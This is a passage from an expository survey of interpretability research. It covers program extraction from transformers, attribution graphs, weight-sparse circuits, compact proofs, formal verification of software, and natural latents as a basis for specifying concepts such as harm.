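Match accuracy covers inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program has to reproduce whatever erratic answers a network gives beyond 50. This could be unfair to networks that don't generalise, so Huang and colleagues retested six that were almost perfect on short inputs but did badly on the longest ones. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six passed the step that makes layer normalisation linear, which they had previously failed. For the other three, match accuracy stayed near zero, even on inputs that the networks handled almost perfectly. Restoring the original layer normalisation didn't help much with most of the failed networks, because they still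 needed a large share of their connections. This is fairly good evidence that a network can do a task well, at least on inputs like those it trained on, without containing a short D-RASP program.

Extraction failed for five formal languages on which networks generalised, and these failures are harder to interpret. One was the language of brackets nested up to three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and replacing 4 with 3 in the rule above gives a correct program for depth three. So a short program for the task exists, but this network relied on layer normalisation in a way the translation doesn't allow. It may have used a different algorithm, or the same one in a form the method can't handle.

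Another of the five languages contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. One line of Python can check this:

```
s.rstrip("2").endswith("0")
```

However, theorists have shown that C-RASP, a close relative of D-RASP, cannot express this language. The theory predicts the failure here, which leaves open whether the network's method could be written as a short program in another programming language.

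## Programs for parts of language models

Nobody has extracted a complete program from a language model. The exact translation that Huang and colleagues used on small transformers produces programs that grow too quickly with depth. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its last layer alone would need more than 10³² `select` lines, by the same count that gave 16 million lines for a four-layer network. Pruning helps only if the network contains a short program. The translation also assumes an older way of representing positions that most current language models don't use. Researchers have instead tried to describe parts of language models, such as the steps behind one answer or what one attention head does.

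### Circuits and programs

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. Huang and colleagues distinguish circuits from programs because a circuit usually applies only to inputs of a particular length and template. For the copying task, a circuit might specify that the head at the sixth position takes its token from the third. The extracted program instead finds the position whose previous token matches the current one, a rule that works for strings of any length.

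In programming terms, a circuit of this kind is more like a trace, the record of what a program did on one run, than like source code. A trace of the champagne code would be

```
origin["champagne"] -> "France"
capital["France"]   -> "Paris"
```

A reader can't tell from the trace what the program does with sake, or with a drink that isn't in the table. Someone could guess the code from enough traces, but other programs would fit the same traces.

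### Attribution graphs

The best-known circuits from large models are Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. To build them, the researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of rebuilding its activations. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. (Circuits can also run through ordinary neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.)

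The researchers then run the model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to the others) and the scaling in its normalisation steps. With these fixed, a feature's input is a sum of contributions. If a "Dallas" feature is active at 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the input of "Texas", and the graph has an arrow of strength 3 from "Dallas" to "Texas". "Error nodes" make up the difference between the transcoder and the real model.

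In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In their attribution graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas". To check the longer path in the model itself, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

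The Oakland graph had the same shape as the Dallas one, but Lindsey and colleagues had to build it separately because the frozen attention patterns and error nodes are specific to one prompt, so a reader has to guess the general rule. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from those successes.

A transcoder also has fixed weights between its features, which could in principle describe every prompt at once. But millions of features share one residual stream, so unrelated features end up with large weights between them. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game had no clear relation to games. These connections have no effect if the features they link are never active together, but they make the list of weights hard to read.

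For addition, Ameisen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only features that were active on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features compute the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimate that the total is around 92. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. They describe this as several heuristics working in parallel rather than one coherent procedure. A faithful program for it would therefore look more like a set of overlapping rules than the short digit-carrying loop that MIPS extracted from a small network.

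Freezing attention also leaves out why heads attend to particular words, which is the most interesting part of some computations. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. In RASP's terms, the graph shows what `aggregate` moved but leaves out the `select`.

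The transcoder may also solve a problem differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* showed, in a small network whose circuit was known, that a transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step paths. The "Texas" step is still fairly believable, because this error tends to hide steps and because the California swap worked in the real model. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because this error could produce it even if the model has no such shortcut.

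### Code for attention heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention patterns, which attribution graphs leave out. They used a language model to write Python functions that predict where each head attends. For each head, they recorded attention patterns on simple children's stories and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of which tokens attended to which, and how strongly. Claude then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a full table of attention weights. It revised the code once, after seeing the sentences on which the function did best and worst.

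Many of the programs that fit well are simple. A very common pattern is for every token to attend to the first one:

```
def attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    weights = np.zeros((n, n))
    weights[:, 0] = 1
    return weights
```

The researchers scored a program by how much its table Â overlaps with the head's real table A:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Suppose a token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the previous one, while the program predicts that all of it goes to the first. The smaller of the actual and predicted values at each position add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The score is therefore stricter than it sounds, because the program placed 80% of the attention correctly.

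Researchers wrote programs for all 1,664 attention heads of four models, for about $150. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 Small, 74% for TinyLlama 1.1B and 79% for Llama 3.2 3B, although a table in the paper's appendix gives only 61% and 67% for the first two. The fourth model, BERT-base, had a lower overlap. Its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which gives a program more to predict.

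These averages use the best program in the whole collection for each head. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, Claude had written that program for a different head. The programs it wrote for the heads themselves had average overlaps of 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama. So Claude was not very good at explaining the particular head it was shown, but some of its programs described general patterns that fit many heads.

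The researchers tested whether the programs could replace the heads by substituting them into the running models. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across the three models other than BERT. Scores on question-answering tests didn't fall much until the researchers had replaced 30% to 40% of the heads. They conclude that their method almost completely captures what up to 30% to 40% of heads do.

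That conclusion seems too strong, because many of the replaced heads do very little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to roughly a quarter of the heads harmed perplexity about as little as replacing them with programs. On the question-answering tests, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were removed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced were mostly "attention sinks", which put their attention on an early token and contribute almost nothing. A program can match such a head perfectly without explaining any of the model's abilities. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama are better evidence, since the programs did better than deletion at every level tested.

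Even a perfect program of this kind would describe only part of what a head does, because the code replaces the attention pattern while the head's own matrices still compute the vector it moves. In the champagne prompt, the code could specify that a head at "is" attends to "champagne", but not whether the head moves information about France, wine or the letter "c". A researcher would still need probes or interventions to find those concepts in the vectors.

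The program also starts from the text, whereas a real head starts from what earlier layers have computed. To imitate a head that attends to the subject of a sentence, the program has to find the subject itself, so the researchers gave Claude language-processing libraries. A head that attends to a country the model identified in earlier layers would be much harder to imitate.

A head's parameters determine where it attends and what it moves, so another approach is to have a language model read them directly. Kundu (2026) tried this in *Same Fix, Different Weights* with the middle layers of three small models that predict text one character at a time. In all 15 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly included the head that does the copying, but it also answered "English" every time it was asked which language the model had learned from. Only one of the three had trained on English, while the others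 had trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. Claude seems to have recognised a familiar structure in the weights and guessed the language.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Circuits are hard to read partly because nearly every component in an ordinary transformer connects to every other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. To remove most of these connections, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

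Each neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few places, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* notes that this limit also rules out the stray connections that make a transcoder's weights hard to interpret.

The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. They froze as many components as possible at their average values while keeping the model's loss on the task below a target. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well.

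One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and single channels of the residual stream, and 9 connections. An early MLP computes two quantities at each position. One is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first as its key and the second as its value. In the notation of the extracted programs, with clearer names, this is roughly

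```
s = select(k=is_quote)
kind = aggregate(s=s, v=quote_type)
answer = '"' if kind > 0 else "'"
```

If the code so far is `print("hello`, `is_quote` is high only at the opening quotation mark, so nearly all the attention goes there. The head copies the positive value of `quote_type`, and the model closes the string with a double quotation mark. The description shows both where the head attends and what it copies, and one component writes each variable and one reads it. The description also mentions no particular positions, so this circuit is much closer to a program than an attribution graph is.

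Another circuit shows why such a description still needs testing on longer inputs. This circuit closes a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is inside another list. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 averages 0.1, so the model classifies both correctly. But a nested list with 2 open brackets in 20 tokens also averages 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a flat list.

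Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model, with no parts frozen. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, so they may use a method similar to the circuit's. Huang and colleagues' bracket program uses counts instead of averages, so it avoids the problem with long inputs.

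Predicting a new mistake is stronger evidence that the model uses a circuit than finding that a small circuit can do the task. Freezing everything outside the circuit at its average puts the network in a state it never reaches on real text, and a circuit that works in that state may not be the one the model normally uses. The researchers partly address this by showing that removing only the circuit severely harms performance on the task. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduced their main results but still found evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computations.

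The other big problem is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Larger sparse models do better on both measures, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, lists this as unsolved. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones, but they hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

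They therefore want to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's `quote_type` from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

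Without a bridge between a dense and a sparse model, it is hard to tell whether they use the same circuit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of a transformer with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared a dense version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The important attention heads in the two models seemed to overlap a lot, but many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule for breaking ties can pick the same heads in both models. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. The overlap between groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

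### Code for single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried to explain sparse models without choosing tasks first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight to zero, found the positions in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and gave those passages to a language model. It wrote short Python conditions for when the weight matters, such as

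```
tokens[pos-1] == '"' and tokens[pos].isalpha()
```

which is true of a word straight after a quotation mark.

To score a condition, they removed the weight at every position, then restored it only where the condition was true. For example, if removing the weight raised the loss by 0.010 and restoring it at those positions cut the rise to 0.002, restoring it undid 80% of the rise. A condition passed if restoring the weight where it was true undid at least 75% of the rise, restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the condition was true at no more than half of all positions. Without the last rule, a condition that was always true would pass.

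| Model | Nonzero weights explained (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0 |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6 |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4 |

These figures count only weights whose conditions passed reliably on new text. The two story models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparsity helps. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. A condition that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes there, just as the programs for attention heads leave out what the heads move.

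## Checking an extracted program

Suppose researchers extract a complete program from a network that recommends daily doses of paracetamol, and want to check whether the network is safe. They write a specification (a precise statement of what the program should do) that limits the daily dose to 4 grams. To show that the network is safe, the program must match the network, because otherwise a proof about the program wouldn't apply to the network. The program must also meet the specification, and the specification must express what people mean by a safe dose. This one doesn't, because 4 grams can be too much for someone with liver disease.

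Anyone who keeps using the original network has to show that the extracted program matches it. Researchers can avoid this by discarding the network and running the program instead. Michaud and colleagues built MIPS with this in mind, to turn networks into programs that people can verify. They argue that without a formal proof, nobody can be certain that a network does what its makers intended. But MIPS works only on small networks.

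### Sampling and proof

The match accuracy of an extracted program is measured on a sample of inputs. If a program and a network agree on all of 10,000 random inputs, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 3 in 10,000. A service that answers a million questions a day could still give 300 daily answers that the program didn't predict. The estimate assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, and someone trying to make the network misbehave will look for inputs that don't.

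A proof covers every input. The simplest kind is to run the program and the network on all of them and compare the results. With four-token inputs and a vocabulary of 64 tokens, this takes 64⁴ = 16,777,216 runs, which is easy for a small network. With 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs, too many for any computer to run. A proof for a network of that size has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, which requires using some fact about how the network works.

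### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on transformers small enough to also check by brute force. Each network receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting values, and the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

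The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44. For the input 20, 5, 23, 22, the head therefore puts about 76% of its attention on 23, 22% on 22 and 2% on 20, and the network outputs 23.

Gross and colleagues wanted to prove statements of the form "this network is right on at least 95% of inputs". Such a proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the parameters never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record is much longer than the argument, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

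| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 |
| Also group the smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2 |
| The same, without an averaging step | 2 million | 34.9 |

The proof in the second row relies on the head's output being a weighted average. If the network gets the answer right when 5 fills the spare positions and when 20 does, it also gets it right when they hold a mixture of 5s and 20s. So the proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower.

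The third proof also uses the fact that the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. It groups those numbers together and assumes that the head copies whichever one would push the network furthest toward a wrong answer. If the network is still right in that case, it is right for every number in the group.

The averaging step in the last two rows shows how knowing the mechanism improves a proof. Suppose two parts of the network contribute to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the same number y. When y is 0 they contribute 0 and 10, and when y is 1 they contribute 10 and 0, so the total is always 10. A proof that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately only guarantees a total of 0, because it allows y to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. If the researcher knows that the second part depends mostly on y, the proof can add that part's average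 for each y to the first part before taking minimums. The first part is then 10 for either value of y, so the guarantee rises to 10.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Running every input amounts to describing the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The proof in the second row leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. On this view, understanding a network means being able to replace a big table with a small one. For example, the attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. The rows are nearly identical, so one row and a limit on the error can replace all 64.

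The guarantee also measures how good the explanation is. Proofs that relied on the description "attention depends only on the size of the number" tended to guarantee more for those of the 151 networks that fit it better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging mechanistic explanations from any source, because simpler explanations allow shorter proofs and more accurate ones allow tighter guarantees. This test is stricter than the usual one, in which researchers freeze the unexplained parts at their averages, because a proof has to assume that those parts take their worst possible values.

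The grade can be too low for the same reason. The networks in the last row of the table are right more than 99.9% of the time, so a guarantee of 34.9% reflects the limits of the proof more than the networks' accuracy. Gross and colleagues found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They could see that the head copies numbers, but not how it fits 64 of them into 32 dimensions, so they had to multiply out the matrices and inspect the result.

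### How small errors add up

The biggest problem they found is that small unexplained errors grow when a proof combines them. The table of attention scores comes from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the finished table with a single repeated row causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix with a simple version before multiplying takes much less computation, and each replacement also causes only a small error. But the proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, and that limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error. In the worst case, this reduces the guaranteed accuracy almost to zero.

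Depth makes this much worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the rule for a network with many layers:

error limit after a layer = K × (error limit before it) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If K is 2 and every layer adds a new error of 0.01, the limit is 0.03 after two layers and 10.23 after ten, about a thousand times the error from one layer. In a real run, the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. To use that in a proof, one has to show that they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

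*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that a 2025 study of networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes addition modulo 113, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. People still had to write these proofs by hand for each task, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives a recipe for building one automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rewrites the activations of many layers using a single list of features. One feature can then follow a pattern as it persists or changes from layer to layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains.

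The recipe keeps only the strongest feature acting on each neuron and counts the effect of all the others as error. This error was large in a small model that writes children's stories, where the strongest feature accounted for just 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder to concentrate its features raised this to 60% with almost no drawback. With a moderate penalty to encourage this concentration, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 10% before. The resulting guarantees are meaningful for a single MLP layer but still too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model.

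Another response is to settle for a good estimate instead of a proof. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on any inputs. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method tracks the activations' means, how they vary together and some finer details of their distribution from layer to layer.

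On networks with four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer, this method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It is especially useful for rare events. The neuron's input exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million runs, so a sampler would need millions of runs to see it happen once, while the formula gives the probability immediately. Estimating rare failures this way would help safety researchers, but the networks in these experiments had random parameters, and the inputs followed a simple mathematical distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of the text people type. Unlike a proof, an estimate can also be wrong without any warning.

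### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved matches between circuits and image classifiers over small regions of inputs, rather than over all inputs. Each region contains an image and every slightly altered version of it, which amounts to infinitely many inputs. To check a circuit, they gave it and the full network the same input, and used a program called a verifier to determine whether any input in the region would make their outputs differ by more than a set amount.

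Circuits found this way held over the whole region in every case, by construction. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by testing samples did, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 for small colour photographs, but they took about 50 minutes each to find instead of a quarter of a second.

Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits found by the common practice of freezing everything outside the circuit at zero or at its average. When they let the frozen parts take any values they could reach over the region, only 33% to 63% of these circuits still matched the network. At least in these networks, many circuits found by freezing depend on the particular values the researchers chose.

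Even with a proven match, a circuit can contain unnecessary parts. In one of the paper's examples, a circuit computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The two x₁'s cancel, so the circuit returns x₂. Removing only one x₁ breaks the circuit, which makes each look essential, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

One could run the same check with an extracted program in place of the circuit, if the program's operations were simple enough for the verifier. But today's verifiers can't handle the largest models, and "slightly altered" is hard to define for text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

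### Proofs about programs

Showing that a program meets its specification can be much easier than showing that it matches a network. The program that MIPS extracted for binary addition keeps a carried digit and updates it at each step. To prove it correct, one shows that every step satisfies

carry + x + y = output + 2 × (new carry).

Each of the three inputs is 0 or 1, so there are eight cases, and all eight work. When we multiply each step by its place value and add the steps up, the carries in the middle cancel and only the sum is left. The eight checks therefore show that the program is right for numbers of any length, as long as there is room for the last carry. This was possible because someone could see what `carry` was for.

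AI has recently made it much easier to produce such proofs for ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work had previously taken experts years. According to *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, Claude turned existing tests, which feed a program many inputs and check for crashes, into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but nobody has to read it, because a separate program called Rocq checks every step.

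The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected through years of testing, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes. Its guarantees cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a simulated version of Linux, and only the properties stated in the specifications.

These proofs don't concern anything a network has learned. The code that runs a language model is ordinary software, and a similar proof could show that it multiplies its matrices without writing outside its memory. But that proof would hold for any parameters, whether the model was helpful, deceptive or untrained.

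Specifications were also unusually easy to get for the libraries, because a crash is bad in any program and a computer can detect one. A dangerous answer from a network doesn't cause a crash, and a computer can't distinguish it from a good answer unless somebody has specified the difference.

### When the specification is missing or wrong

In another Anthropic experiment, Claude Mythos 5 found more bugs when it was given the rule that the code was meant to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers asked the model to find 21 known bugs in which software broke such a rule. When the model tried to write informal proofs that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to work out the rules itself and all 21 if it was given the rule to check. In ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rule and 20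 with it. Newer Claude models have memorized many of the older bugs from training, which may have raised all four figures, but memorization doesn't explain the gap between the results with and without the rule.

Specifications can contain bugs. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which presents one side of a public dispute, alleges that the formal specification of a verified cryptography library had contained an error since its first version in August 2024. The proof that should have compared the code with the specification had been marked as assumed, so the checker did not detect that they differed.

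A proof about a program can also be correct while the software the program depends on fails. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tests a verified version of the compression library zlib with many unusual inputs and finds a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof. The proof was based on the assumption that the runtime worked.

In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about companies that build AI for this kind of verification, Metz notes that someone must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. The requirement is clear for a compression library, where decompressing a compressed file must return the original, but there is no such formula for "never harm anyone".

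### Specifying harm

None of the ways of writing a concept as code works well for harm. Using the network's own concept vector for harm in the specification would be unclear and also circular, because a network with a slightly wrong concept of harm would still meet the specification.

An alternative is to ask when two systems that learn about the same world must form the same concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this. If harm were such a concept, a specification could refer to it without defining it, and we could be sure that something in the network corresponded to it.

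### Natural latents

A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but that explains what we do observe. For example, a coin's bias explains how often it lands heads. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations, such as two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

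The coin's bias does this. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 700 heads in the first batch will expect about 700 in the second, but someone who already knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing about the second batch from the first.

*Redundancy* means that either set of observations is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The question of whether heads or tails came up more often nearly meets this condition, since the answer is usually the same for both batches. The answers tend to differ only if the coin is almost fair. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the other, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair coin flip.

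Many variables meet only one of the conditions. The side that came up more often isn't a mediator, because someone who knows that heads won both batches can still use 700 heads in one to predict about 700 in the other. The exact sequence of flips in the first batch is trivially a mediator, but nobody can work it out from the second batch. The bias comes close to meeting both conditions, because each batch gives roughly the same estimate of it. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container also comes close. A thermometer in any part of the gas gives about the same reading, and once the temperature is known, measuring the molecules in one part is almost no help in predicting those in a distant part.

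Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. For example, if Alice uses the coin's bias, 0.7, and Bob uses the odds, 7 to 3, then Alice's value is 7/(7 + 3). The same formula works if Bob also tracks the coin's colour.

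To prove this, first suppose Alice's latent is natural. She can then read it from either batch, so it is information that the batches share. Bob's latent must contain everything they share, because the batches are independent once his latent is known. His latent therefore determines hers. For the converse, suppose Bob's latent determines Alice's whichever latent he uses. He could use either batch itself as his latent, so Alice must be able to work hers out from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

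If the conditions are slightly off, knowing Bob's latent still leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's. In the coin example, knowing the bias leaves about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

To apply this to harm, let Alice be a person and Bob a network. X₁ might be a patient's medical record and X₂ the patient's own account of the same week. Harm doesn't mediate between the two sources, because they also share information about the patient's age, job and much else. But half of the theorem is enough. If one can tell from either source alone whether the patient came to harm, then any latent that mediates between the sources determines the answer, and a network with such a latent has that information.

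Redundancy probably holds for a broken leg. It fails when the two sources disagree, as they may well do about an insult, a lost opportunity or a drug that shortens life by a month. People also argue about these cases. Natural latents may therefore define a concept in clear cases but leave it undefined in disputed ones, which a specification also needs to cover.

The theorem guarantees that a function exists, but it doesn't limit how complicated the function is. An encrypted letter, for example, can determine the date of an attack even though the date is hard to recover without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Researchers studying a network would still need the same probes and interventions as before, though the theorem gives them somewhat more reason to expect to find something.

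### Concepts that people may lack

The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions will also fail as networks become better than people at prediction. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Researchers could locate, measure and manipulate the representation of such a distinction without ever being able to express what it distinguishes. The argument isn't about ideas that are merely new, which anyone could follow once they heard them.

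One argument is based on counting. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible states. A property divides those states into the ones that have it and the ones that don't, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. Only a tiny fraction of them can be described briefly. If activations were infinitely precise, some properties would have no finite description.

This is true but shows very little, because nearly all of those properties are arbitrary collections of states that no network uses. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and say that only experiments can settle what trained models contain. Models learn mostly from text people wrote, so we should expect their concepts to overlap heavily with ours.

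Pierucci and colleagues make a better argument about search methods. Probes and concept vectors find only what somebody chose to look for, and even when a method doesn't start from a human concept, researchers tend to judge its results by whether people can label them. So the familiar concepts that researchers keep finding are weak evidence that networks contain few unfamiliar ones. To find unfamiliar concepts, the paper proposes looking for structures that recur across many prompts and have specific effects when researchers change them, but whose labels differ between labelling methods. Such a structure might instead be a mixture of ordinary concepts, or a human concept that the available labelling tools handle badly, and these possibilities would be hard to rule out.

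Researchers could still prove properties of a program that contains untranslatable concepts, because a proof checker doesn't require variables to have meaningful names. For example, if the paracetamol program contained a variable `x_4071` that nobody could interpret, researchers could prove that no value of it leads to a dose above 4 grams. They would have more trouble with the specification, because they might not notice that `x_4071` tracks a danger to patients that the specification should mention.

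### Proposals for verified AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, who also worked on MIPS, and Steve Omohundro argue that powerful AI can be controlled only if people build it so that it provably meets their requirements. They propose using advanced AI to extract what networks have learned into checkable code and to write the proofs. People wouldn't have to trust that AI, because a small, simple program can check its proofs, which is far easier than finding them.

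In 2023 it was reasonable to object that formal proofs took too much work to write for real software. The proofs for 123 libraries have made that objection much weaker. Progress on extracting code from large networks has been far slower.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and a large group that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a more general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure. The framework doesn't necessarily require extracting a program from the AI system, since the verifier can instead check a plan that the system proposes. This avoids the problem of matching a program to a network, but much of the difficulty then lies in making the world model accurate. For example, a guarantee that a power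 grid will stay stable may not hold if the model of the grid is wrong.

In 2025, Thane Ruthenis proposed a research agenda for training a world model directly in a symbolic, modular form that people can read, separate from any agent. The program wouldn't have to match a network, because it would itself be the learned model, and a specification could refer directly to the parts that represent concepts such as "person". The plan depends on the world dividing up into concepts in a way that different minds share, a possibility that natural latents make precise. It also requires a training method that doesn't exist yet. Systems such as DreamCoder learn readable programs only for much narrower subjects, and a model of the world would also need a vast store of facts.

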